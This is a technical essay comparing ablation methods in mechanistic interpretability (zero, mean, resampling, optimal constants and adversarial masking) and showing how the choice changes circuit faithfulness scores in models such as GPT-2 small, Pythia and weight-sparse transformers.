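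This is not a flaw for Redwood's original purpose. If a component carries nothing relevant to the task, its value on another input can't push the model towards a wrong answer, so if it does, the claim of irrelevance was false. It becomes a problem when researchers use the size of the damage to measure how important a component is, because some of the damage comes from misleading the model (spoofing) rather than depriving it of information. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage from zeros, means and resampled values in their experiments.

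As with means, the choice of inputs matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that resampling removes only what varies across them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses components that recognise a political leader or the need for a country as the answer, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

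Gao and colleagues found that swapping values within pairs of similar prompts made it much easier for circuits to score well than mean ablation did, but the circuits were unsatisfying on inspection. In one task, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the test did not measure the part of the circuit that copies the name. Drawing replacements from the model's whole training distribution instead made the test much harder to pass than mean ablation. Two papers that report "resampling" may therefore have used very different tests.

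Results also vary with the replacement drawn. McGrath and colleagues took replacement values from 15 other prompts. On average, these brought the ablated layer's direct contribution to the preferred token close to zero, but the effect varied substantially between replacements. Averaging over many draws differs from mean ablation because resampling runs the model with each value and averages the results, while mean ablation runs the model once with the average value, which may never occur.

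### Combinations that never occur

Although each resampled value comes from a real input, the next layer may receive a combination that no single text would produce, such as one head's output from a recipe and another's from a legal contract. This is a version of Redwood's own objection to means. *How to use and interpret activation patching* claims only that swapping values between prompts tends to keep a model closer to its normal states than using zeros or means does.

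The online appendix to *Causal scrubbing* discusses how many inputs to draw from. Suppose four components are irrelevant, two feeding into one part of the network and two into another. The experimenter could take all four values from one other input, take each pair from its own input, or use four different inputs. Redwood uses one input for each pair by default. Taking every value from a separate input allows more swaps and so tests a stronger claim. But the result would then depend on how the experimenter had divided the network into nodes, since an attention layer can be one node or eight. Using separate inputs would also destroy correlations that the network may reasonably need.

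According to the appendix, all three options are valid but test slightly different hypotheses. Someone who claims that two components are irrelevant must also decide whether the relationship between them is irrelevant. In the induction-head experiment, the group took the replacement values for each example from a single other text, which kept them consistent with one another.

### Errors that cancel

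False hypotheses can also pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, from March 2023, tests the method on small programs that the experimenters wrote themselves, so they knew how each one worked. One program adds four random digits in a fixed order, and the experimenters tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The correct order gave a squared error of 0, as did swapping the first two digits, which doesn't change the sums. For the other orders, the error grew with the number of steps they got wrong. Shuffled labels gave 68.2, about twice what a program would get by always guessing the average total of 18.

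The method failed on programs that make mistakes. In one case the task was to report whether two bits differ, and the program returned the first bit. The false hypothesis was that it returned the second. Both had an average error of 0.5, so scrubbing did not reveal that the hypothesis was false. This example is extreme because shuffled labels also gave 0.5. With no gap between the reference and the program, loss recovered is undefined.

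A better example is a program that sums a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in the list is either +1 or −1. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores this number, so scrubbing replaces it with the last number of another list chosen at random. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases +1 becomes −1, which cancels the error, and in the remaining quarter −1 becomes +1, which raises it to 4. The average error is still 2, while shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

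A false hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is. In an example from the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a model has to guess a bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it gains 10 or loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which is the best strategy available and averages 0.25 points. The false hypothesis is that it guesses in easy rounds but computes the right answer in hard ones. Scrubbing then replaces half the hard inputs with easy ones on which the model's guess matches the right answer to the hard input. The average rises to about 2.6 points because the replacements are selected using the right answers.

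*Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at the loss on each example instead of the average. In the adding program, this would show that some errors had fallen to 0 and others had doubled. Chan and colleagues had considered comparing the full behaviour of the two models but preferred averages, because otherwise a hypothesis would also have to explain random noise in the model's outputs. That is a fair reason if the question is only why a model does well on average, but it is less convincing if the explanation has to hold on new data, where effects that cancelled on the old data may no longer cancel.

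Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, replied in the comments that causal scrubbing computes one strong prediction of a hypothesis, which researchers can compare with the facts. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis. But he rejected the complaint that the test is too strict, because a hypothesis that correctly describes the network should pass under any swaps that the hypothesis allows. He remained unsure how bad a middling score is.

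As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis and seeing whether the predicted loss changes. A related suggestion in the comments is to use the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis allows, instead of random ones. For the adding program, this would mean always replacing the last number with +1, which would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and lower the score from 100% to 75%. One of the experimenters agreed that a worst-case test would avoid their counterexamples, but expected it to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

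## The case for choosing the ablation by optimisation

Zeros, means and resampled values all follow a rule fixed before the experiment, and each can damage the model beyond removing information. Li and Janson instead search for the constant that damages the model least, so that the remaining damage comes mostly from the lost information. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for the ablation that damages the model most. They reason that if part of a network is unimportant, the model should keep working whichever pieces of that part someone removes.

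### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson ask how well a model could do on a task without a given component if nothing else in the model changed. They measure the cost by the ablation loss gap, which is the expected loss of the ablated model minus that of the original. Their loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The original therefore has a loss of 0, and the gap is

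Δ = E[L(M(x, A), M(x))],

where M(x) is the original model's output on input x, M(x, A) is its output when the component takes the value A, and L is the divergence between the two. The gap can't be negative, so a circuit can't score better than the full model, as it can when researchers measure the probability of the right answer.

A replacement value carries no information about the input if it is statistically independent of the input. Li and Janson call any such replacement total ablation. Zeros and means qualify because they are the same for every input, and a resampled value qualifies because it comes from a separate random draw. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that gives the lowest expected loss, and no total ablation can do better:

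1. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the component always has the value a. By definition, g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
2. Take any total ablation and consider only the runs in which the replacement A happened to equal a. Because A is independent of the input, these runs contain the usual mix of inputs, so their average loss is g(a).
3. The overall loss is therefore the average of g(A) over the values that A takes. An average can't be lower than the lowest value that goes into it, so

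Δ_opt = g(a*) ≤ E[g(A)] = Δ.

The average has a single term, g(0), for zero ablation, while for resampling it runs over all the values the component takes on the dataset. The proof doesn't cover methods where the replacement depends on the input, such as adding noise to the real value, because step 2 fails for them.

The best constant carries no more information about the input than any other total ablation. Li and Janson therefore attribute all damage beyond Δ_opt to misleading the model (spoofing). Δ_opt can still include some spoofing, because every value a component could take may point to some definite input.

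There is no formula for a*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The mean would be the best constant if the rest of the network were linear and the loss were squared error, but neither is true here. Because the descent may stop short of the best constant, the measured gap is an upper limit on the true Δ_opt.

### Gaps measured in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately on the name-completion task. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

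| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the typical component, the choice of replacement value caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

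The counterfactual row is the most informative. The replacement comes from a nearly identical sentence, so it removes less information than a constant does, and the proof allows its gap to be smaller than the optimal one. Yet its average gap was more than eight times the optimal one. The two gaps were close for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. This fits the idea of spoofing, since swapping a component that carries a name would push the model towards a wrong name. Li and Janson similarly argue about circuits that if a method removes less information but does more damage, it must be doing something other than removing information.

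They still regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods, and optimal ablation ranks components most similarly to it, with a rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. But counterfactual ablation needs pairs of prompts that match token by token, while optimal ablation uses a constant and needs no matching prompt. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so most of the replacement activations would come from the wrong word.

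### Circuits with optimised constants

To test circuits, Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections between components and searched for small sets of connections that could do a task on their own. On the name task, the best 1,000-connection circuit under optimal ablation had a gap 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

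They also rescored circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, for the name task and for completing sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's on names and 42% lower on years. Under the other ablations, the search found smaller circuits with gaps 84–85% lower on names and 70–84% lower on years.

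Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the people who found those circuits had studied the model closely and a good measure should rate their work highly. But the result would be the same if the optimised constants were compensating for whatever the circuits lacked.

### Can a constant supply the answer?

Suppose the answer to a task is "yes" on 90% of prompts, the full model is always right and nearly certain, and an experimenter ablates the only component that distinguishes the two cases. A neutral constant would make the model give each answer a probability of 50%, for a gap of 0.69 nats. The best constant would make it give "yes" a probability of 90%, for a gap of 0.33 nats. Using the best constant is reasonable for measuring the component's importance, since the base rate carries no information about the current prompt. It is less reasonable for testing a claim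 that the rest of the model is a circuit that does the task, because the constant supplies a useful default answer from outside the circuit.

Li and Janson considered a more extreme version of this worry, that the constants work like extra training and make unrelated parts of the model perform the task. They tested it by comparing circuits found by their search with random circuits of similar size. They tested each searched circuit with the ablation used to find it.

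| Task | Ablation | Random circuits | Searched circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 |
| Names | Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 |
| Years | Mean | 1.010 | 0.033 |
| Years | Optimal | 0.900 | 0.029 |

The constants can't make an arbitrary set of connections do either task. To save computing time, the constants had only 200 rounds of training instead of the usual 10,000, but in a smaller test, more training improved the random circuits only slightly.

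The milder worry remains, because optimal ablation helps random circuits about as much as searched ones. Compared with mean ablation, it reduced the gap on names by 40% for random circuits and 33% for the searched circuit, and on years by 11% and 12% respectively. So a lower gap under optimal ablation isn't in itself evidence that a circuit explains more. A comparison with the gap for random circuits is better evidence.

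Backup components cause a different problem. In the three-module example that Chan and colleagues used to argue against zero and mean ablation, module M3 supplies the answer only when M2 outputs 0. Optimal ablation would replace M2's output with 0, and M2 would appear to do nothing. This correctly answers Li and Janson's question, since the model could do without M2, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know what the model normally uses. They acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms that are normally unused, but argue that a model is unlikely to keep many of them for a complex task because they waste capacity. GPT-2 small's backup heads for the name task are an exception.

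Optimal ablation makes circuits look better because it lowers the loss of the circuit itself, but it would make every SAE score lower. For an SAE, it would supply only the reference loss, which would be the lowest of any total ablation. Optimal ablation also wouldn't fix the problem at the site in Gemma-7B where mean ablation improved the model's predictions. The best constant would improve them at least as much, so the ablated loss would still be below the model's original loss unless the loss were measured against the model's own predictions.

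### Parts that cancel

All the circuit tests described so far overwrite everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq and colleagues object that this can remove important parts whose effects cancel each other out.

A hypothetical task has two possible answers. Circuit C raises the right answer's logit by 2 relative to the wrong one. Outside the circuit, component A raises it by another 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Each answer is right half the time, so the outputs of A and B both average to zero, and mean ablation is the same as zero ablation.

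| Components left running | Logit difference | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| C, A and B (full model) | 2 | 0.13 |
| C only | 2 | 0.13 |
| C and A | 7 | 0.001 |
| C and B | −3 | 3.05 |

The circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because C alone matches the full model. It also has a perfect completeness score of 0, because A and B without C give a logit difference of 0. Yet with only A removed, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 95%. Ablating A and B independently at random, each half the time, gives an average loss of 0.83 nats, while an adversary that picks the worst subset would find a loss of 3.05 nats.

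A hand-picked circuit would miss such a pair only by bad luck. The risk is greater when an algorithm selects a few parts out of thousands, because leaving out parts that cancel each other out makes the circuit smaller without raising the loss. The faithfulness scores in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and those of Arora and colleagues can't rule this out. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the problem affects a large fraction of work on finding circuits, although they demonstrate it only in their own model.

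If A and B cancel on every input, one could reply that a short explanation should leave both out because the model's output doesn't depend on the pair. Bushnaq and colleagues want a stricter standard so that they can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole network. Suppose C explains one prompt, while C and B together explain another. The combined explanation contains C and B, and it gives the wrong answer on the first prompt.

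They also describe an extreme case in which each text in the dataset gets its own invented set of weights, made to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. These weights would match every output perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works. The scheme fails if the weights for other texts can be left switched on and must not change the output.

For a given circuit and text, the two kinds of optimisation lie on either side of zero ablation. The best constants do no more damage than zeros, and zeroing everything outside the circuit is one of the adversary's options, so

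Δ_opt ≤ Δ_zero ≤ Δ_adv.

A circuit that survives the adversary would therefore also do well under optimal ablation. The circuit in the example shows that the reverse isn't true.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues apply this standard to a network's weights in a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

1. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts plus a remainder that training keeps small. Each part is a rank-one matrix, which reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns.
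2. A second network takes in the model's activations and gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
3. VPD multiplies each part by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from none to full.
4. Training adjusts the parts and the importances to keep the masked model's predictions close to the original's, as measured by KL divergence. It does this for random values of r (stochastic ablation) and for values chosen by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible (adversarial ablation). Further penalties keep importances low and favour parts that the model rarely needs.

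An earlier version of the method used only random masks. The group found that an adversary could do much more damage than random masks did, because a random mask seldom selects the worst combination.

VPD scales weights up and down, so it needs no replacement activation. It still resembles zero ablation, because a part at zero strength adds nothing to its matrix's output.

### How well the decomposition holds up

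The group applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever used and an average of 205 mattered at each token. With random masks the loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model, a difference the group also expresses as training compute. Adversarial masks raised the loss far more, by an amount that depended on the number of gradient ascent steps used to find them.

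| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. Counting that zeroed model as 0% makes for a generous scale. The masked model after 160 steps would score 62%, even though it did worse than a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens, which could diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats. The result at 80 steps would score 94%.

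Case studies show what the adversary adds. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The group looked for the parts needed for this prediction once with an adversary and once using only the importances as masks, which removes all the unimportant parts together.

| Search method | Parts kept | Probability of "her", unimportant parts removed together | Probability of "her", adversarial masks |
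|---|---|---|---|
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two plausible pathways. One carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. They match the strongest pathways among the 150 almost exactly, and they also produce "her" after "The lady lost". The small circuit seems to be a sound account of the main route to the answer. But it would be wrong to conclude that the other parts of the model are unimportant, because some of them can change the prediction. Using random masks in the search did not fix this. That search kept 14 parts, and the adversary again reduced the probability to below 0.0005.

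Bracket closing allows a check against the original model, which predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. When the group removed the parts that write the output of the second attention layer at "v", the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the corresponding parts from a circuit of 158 parts found with the adversary. With adversarial masks on everything outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015. With all the parts outside the circuit removed together, it stayed at about 1.000, which would suggest that the attention layer didn't matter.

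### Limits on the adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because an unlimited adversary would make good explanations fail too. A network in superposition can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and those inactive on a given input still add a little noise. Suppose 100 of them each shift a logit by 0.1, up or down at random. Together they typically shift it by about 1. An adversary that removed every downward shift would leave about 50 upward ones, which add up to 5. The model's answer could then change even though none of those circuits was useful for that input.

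To make this harder, the group's tests require the adversary to choose one value of r per part for a whole batch of 128 texts with 512 tokens each. A mask should then do damage across many texts only if it exposes a real flaw, rather than noise in one text. The adversary still has nearly 39,000 values to tune on about 65,000 tokens, so it may fit some of the batch's noise. During training, it carries its masks over from one batch to the next and takes only three steps per batch to save computing time.

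The group has not settled how much robustness is enough, but suggests judging by the ablations someone would realistically make. For example, an engineer might remove the parts that matter only for biology and want the model to behave normally on everything else. The mask for that ablation is unlikely to match one finely tuned to noise. The group still counts the collapse at higher step counts as a shortcoming of its decomposition and expects that much greater robustness is possible.

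The test may also be stricter than necessary. If two rank-one parts belong to a single mechanism, the adversary can remove one and keep the other, even though nobody would claim that half the mechanism works alone.

The number of steps is not a natural unit either, because the divergence an adversary reaches in 20 steps depends on the size of each step and the method of ascent. A figure of 0.83 at 20 steps is therefore comparable only with results from the same adversary. The adversary may also miss the worst mask, so the divergences in the table are lower bounds on the possible damage.

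## How far the ablations disagree

Every method of ablating a component is defensible, so it matters how much a score depends on the method chosen. We can calculate the effect of this choice exactly in a model with only one component.

The model classifies inputs, half of them labelled +1 and half −1. Its component outputs a = 4 for inputs labelled +1 and a = 2 for inputs labelled −1. The rest of the model turns a into a logit z = 4(a − 3) and gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logit is therefore 4 or −4, so the right label always gets a probability of 98.2% and the loss is 0.018 nats.

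Mean ablation sets a to 3 and the logit to 0, so each label gets a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.693 nats. Resampling draws the right value half the time, for a loss of 0.018, and the wrong value the other half, for a loss of 4.018, so the average loss is 2.018. Zero ablation gives a logit of −12 on every input. The loss is then almost zero when the label is −1 and 12 when it is +1, for an average of 6.0.

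Now suppose that inserting an explanation of the component gives a loss of 0.4.

| Reference | Reference loss | Gap | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.693 | 0.675 | 43% |
| Resampling | 2.018 | 2.000 | 81% |
| Zero | 6.000 | 5.982 | 94% |

The explanation adds 0.382 nats in every row, but the unexplained share is nearly nine times as large with the mean as with zero.

The zero-ablation score also depends on an arbitrary detail of the model. If the component's output were 1 or −1 and the logit were 4 times that output, every prediction would stay the same, but zero would be the mean output and the explanation would score 43%. If the output were 14 or 12 and the logit were 4(a − 13), the predictions would again stay the same, but zero ablation would raise the loss by 26 nats and the explanation would score 98.5%. The other two scores are the same in all three versions.

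### Why resampling usually costs more than the mean

The order of the first two rows follows from Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if it curves upwards, so that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a convex function f and a random quantity A, the average of f(A) is at least as large as f at the average of A:

E[f(A)] ≥ f(E[A]).

On any one input, the loss is a convex function of the logit, and in this model the logit is a straight-line function of a. Resampling averages the loss over the component's values, and mean ablation takes the loss at their average, so mean ablation can't give a higher loss than resampling.

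The difference grows with the model's confidence. If the logits were 8 and −8, mean ablation would still give a loss of 0.693, but resampling would give about 4.0. The inequality also holds for language models when a component affects the logits linearly, because next-token loss is convex in the logits.

This order can fail in deep networks, because the layers between a component and the logits are not linear. Suppose three ordinary neurons in a later layer jointly lower the logit when a is between 2 and 4, by as much as 8 when a is 3. They have no effect in the intact model, where a is always 2 or 4, and none under resampling or zero ablation. Mean ablation sets a to 3, which gives a logit of −8 on every input and a loss of 4.0, twice that of resampling. Redwood objects to mean ablation partly because it can put a network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

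In practice, Li and Janson's averages for GPT-2 small followed the expected order, although zeros cost barely more than resampling.

### The name-completion circuit retested

Changing the ablation can change a circuit's own performance as well as the reference. The best-documented case is the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues credited with 87% of the model's performance.

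The prompts come from 15 sentence templates, and the right answer is always the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues computed their means from the same templates filled with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so the means contain no information about the right answer, but they preserve the grammar and the fact that a name comes next.

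*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, July 2024) repeats this test with small variations. The paper lists six choices involved in such an experiment and shows that seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

Researchers can ablate nodes (whole components) or edges (the connections between them). Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating the heads outside it, so heads inside the circuit could still pass information through connections that the description left out. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges instead, the circuit's logit difference rose to nearly 150% of the full model's. The circuit as described therefore matched the model less closely than the one Wang and colleagues had tested.

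Edge ablation can also lower a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits for copying repeated words in five Pythia models. It extracts separate circuits for common and rare words, then tests the connections they all share. Keeping only these connections gave accuracies of 0.12 to 0.62. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components gave 0.51 to 0.99, and in the largest model the difference was 0.85. The extra connections raised the circuit's score in this task, whereas they lowered it in the name task.

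Miller and colleagues also replaced the means with activations from single three-name prompts. This lowered faithfulness for both nodes and edges, but the drop was significant only for nodes. Jensen's inequality can't explain the drop, because the score is a logit difference rather than a loss. If the components affected the logits linearly, resampling and mean ablation would give the same average logit difference, so the drop must come from the nonlinear layers in between.

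The result also depends on how many prompts the mean is taken over. A mean over one prompt is a resampled value, so a mean over a few prompts falls between resampling and mean ablation. In the one-component model, a mean over four random inputs gives an expected loss of 1.08, compared with 0.693 for the true mean. In GPT-2 small, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts, and a mean over about four reproduced the 87%. They suspect that a mean over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.

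Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Some prompts score over 10,000%, which can happen when the full model barely prefers the right name, because the divisor is then close to zero. The original 87% therefore averages over prompts on which the circuit often behaves quite differently from the model.

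On another task, the choice of ablation changes the baseline score. A circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Ablating the whole model with mean activations leaves it right about 33% of the time, which is chance. Ablating it with activations from an athlete in another sport leaves it right 0% of the time, because the replacement always points to a wrong sport. The circuit on its own also scored 0% with these replacements. Miller and colleagues note that this doesn't refute the original study, whose aim was to locate where the model recalls the sport. Ablating that part of the model destroyed performance under both methods.

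### Searching for circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. When an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that does a task, the choice of ablation also affects which components the algorithm keeps.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) studies transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others. The models were trained on Python code, and the paper defines 20 tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

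For each task, a search switches off as many nodes as it can while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. Each node is very small, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. The resulting circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

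Gao and colleagues replace each switched-off node with its mean over the pretraining data, whereas Wang and colleagues used the mean over the task's own templates. Gao and colleagues' circuit therefore has to supply even the information that all prompts for the task share.

The most persuasive evidence for one of the circuits comes from a prediction about the model's mistakes, not from ablation. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

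In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although on one of the three tasks the advantage was slight and one sparse model had none. At the same loss, replacing nodes with zeros gave smaller circuits than replacing them with means in all but one comparison, so Drori used zeros for the rest of the project. A member of the original team commented that they had generally found the opposite.

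Both groups force most activations to be zero on any given input, so zero is a more natural replacement than in an ordinary model. This may explain why zeros worked well for Drori, but not why the two groups disagree. The disagreement could come from differences in their tasks, training data or model depths.

The smaller circuits were less trustworthy. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "when" if the name is female and "is" if it is male. The search found circuits of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the search can build a circuit for a task the model never learned, it can also find one for a real task that the model solves in some other way.

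Individual nodes also behaved differently in the circuit and in the full model. In one circuit for choosing "he" or "she", an attention head gave equal weight to every earlier token, whereas in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still got the right answer because it kept only the parts of the head's output that respond to names.

The clearest test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name, but the search used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore pass by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. This rule always gives the wrong pronoun when both people have the same gender.

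The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly use the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. These circuits used the wrong rule, which was not detectable from their size or loss.

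This counts only partly against the original circuits, because Drori ran all these faithfulness tests with zero ablation. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, but that the one for choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter working on parameter decomposition blamed the removal of many parts at once, which lets the search pick sets whose effects cancel. That problem would affect mean ablation as much as zero ablation. The commenter recommended adversarial ablation.

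Drori also identified a problem unrelated to the replacement value. Removing most of a network shrinks its activations, and the final normalisation step scales them back up, so a weak push towards the right token becomes a strong one. Keeping the full model's scale factors made the circuits much larger. It improved their performance on same-gender sentences in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

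### Which head drives a feature?

The same disagreement can arise when tracing a single SAE feature. In May 2026, an independent researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and picked out a feature that activates when a word or phrase repeats. To find which attention head drives it, the researcher ablated the heads of that layer one at a time on 2,000 token sequences, each containing a repetition. The table shows the change in the feature's activity for four heads.

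| Head | Replaced with zeros | Replaced with its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 looks like the main driver of the feature. With mean ablation, ablating any one head doesn't reduce the feature's activity, and ablating head 2 increases it the most. The researcher had drafted a write-up of head 3 as the source before trying mean ablation.

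Head 3 may still matter despite this result. The means came from the test sequences, all of which contained repetitions. If head 3 responds to every repetition in much the same way, its mean may preserve part of that response and keep the feature active. Several heads might also each contribute a little, or one might make up for the loss of another. Using means from ordinary text would help distinguish these possibilities.

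The two methods gave similar results for another feature in this experiment, which responds to parallel phrasing. When the researcher ablated head 6, that feature lost about 30% of its activity under both methods. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, and the percentages come from a single run.

Larger comparisons have found much closer agreement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also from May 2026, removes circuits for six tasks from five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and measures the loss of accuracy on each task. For circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, the results of zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the circuits were found.

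Some effects still changed in size. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 19.9 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons when the replacement was zero, and by 32.2 points more when it was the mean. The general finding that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks held with both replacements.

These tests also challenge the ablations only mildly, because both runs used the same circuits and removing a circuit leaves most of the model intact. Keeping only the circuit overwrites far more of the model, so the replacement values have more influence. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, found that scores for keeping only the selected heads varied more when the other heads were replaced with zeros than with means. In Llama-3B, another method of selecting heads got the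 highest such scores with zeros on several languages, but removing its heads did much less damage than removing the circuit's heads. The high scores may therefore have come from redundancy, or from zeroing heads that interfered with the task.

Ablations can also disagree less than they appear to. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether the connections found only for words of a certain frequency help most with those words. With resampling, they improved accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points more on those words than on others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. With mean ablation, the difference was not significant in any model, and the paper attributes the original result to resampling.

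The paper's own figures make that doubtful. In the three largest models, the difference was larger with mean ablation (4.8 to 6.9 points) than with resampling, although the mean-ablation difference wasn't significant. Zero ablation can't resolve the question for these models because it left them almost unable to do the task. The better interpretation is that mean and zero ablation were less sensitive tests than resampling.

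### Is there one correct ablation?

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts doesn't define a correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation, because "the ablation partly determines the task". With zero ablation, a circuit for the name task must also work out that a name comes next, while mean ablation over the task's own prompts supplies that information.

Resampling and zero ablation give opposite results for one connection in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known exactly. The transformer computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. The connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves that information, so the connection looks unnecessary, while replacing it with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection look essential.

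An earlier study tested three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and they appeared to do poorly. All three used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer and had every algorithm ablate edges, all three found it perfectly. The earlier scores were low because the algorithms and the reference circuit used different ablations.

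A commenter on a forum post about the work wrote that any clear enough question has a correct ablation. In the commenter's view, zeros suit questions about how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, and the most damaging replacement suits questions about the worst case. For typical behaviour, the commenter wanted the average result over all possible replacements, and regarded means and single resampled values as approximations that are easier to compute. One of the post's writers replied that they had meant the same thing by saying that the ablation determines the task.

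The ablations agree on more than it seems, because choosing one involves deciding both what information to remove and how to remove it. No experiment can show whether knowing that a name comes next is part of the name task, so researchers have to choose whether to remove that information and say what they chose. One writer accepted a commenter's correction that a mean over web text should remove it just as well as zeros.

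The second decision is what to insert once the information is removed, and the sources disagree about it. The commenter's ideal average includes the damage done when a replacement points to a wrong answer. The post's writer objected to this effect of resampling, and Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce it. In the one-component model, mean ablation and resampling remove the same information, but mean ablation increases the loss by 0.693 nats and resampling increases it by 2.018.

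An experiment could settle this second question, at least for people who want circuits that explain the intact model. It would use each ablation method to find circuits for the same tasks, with replacements drawn from the same dataset, and then test which circuits best predict the intact model's behavior on new kinds of input. Drori's same-gender sentences provide one such test, and the next step is to repeat it with means, resampling and adversarial ablation. If one method's circuits predicted best across many tasks and models, that would be a good reason to prefer it generally. If the best method depended on the kind of prediction, researchers would also have to choose the replacement value according to what they want to predict.

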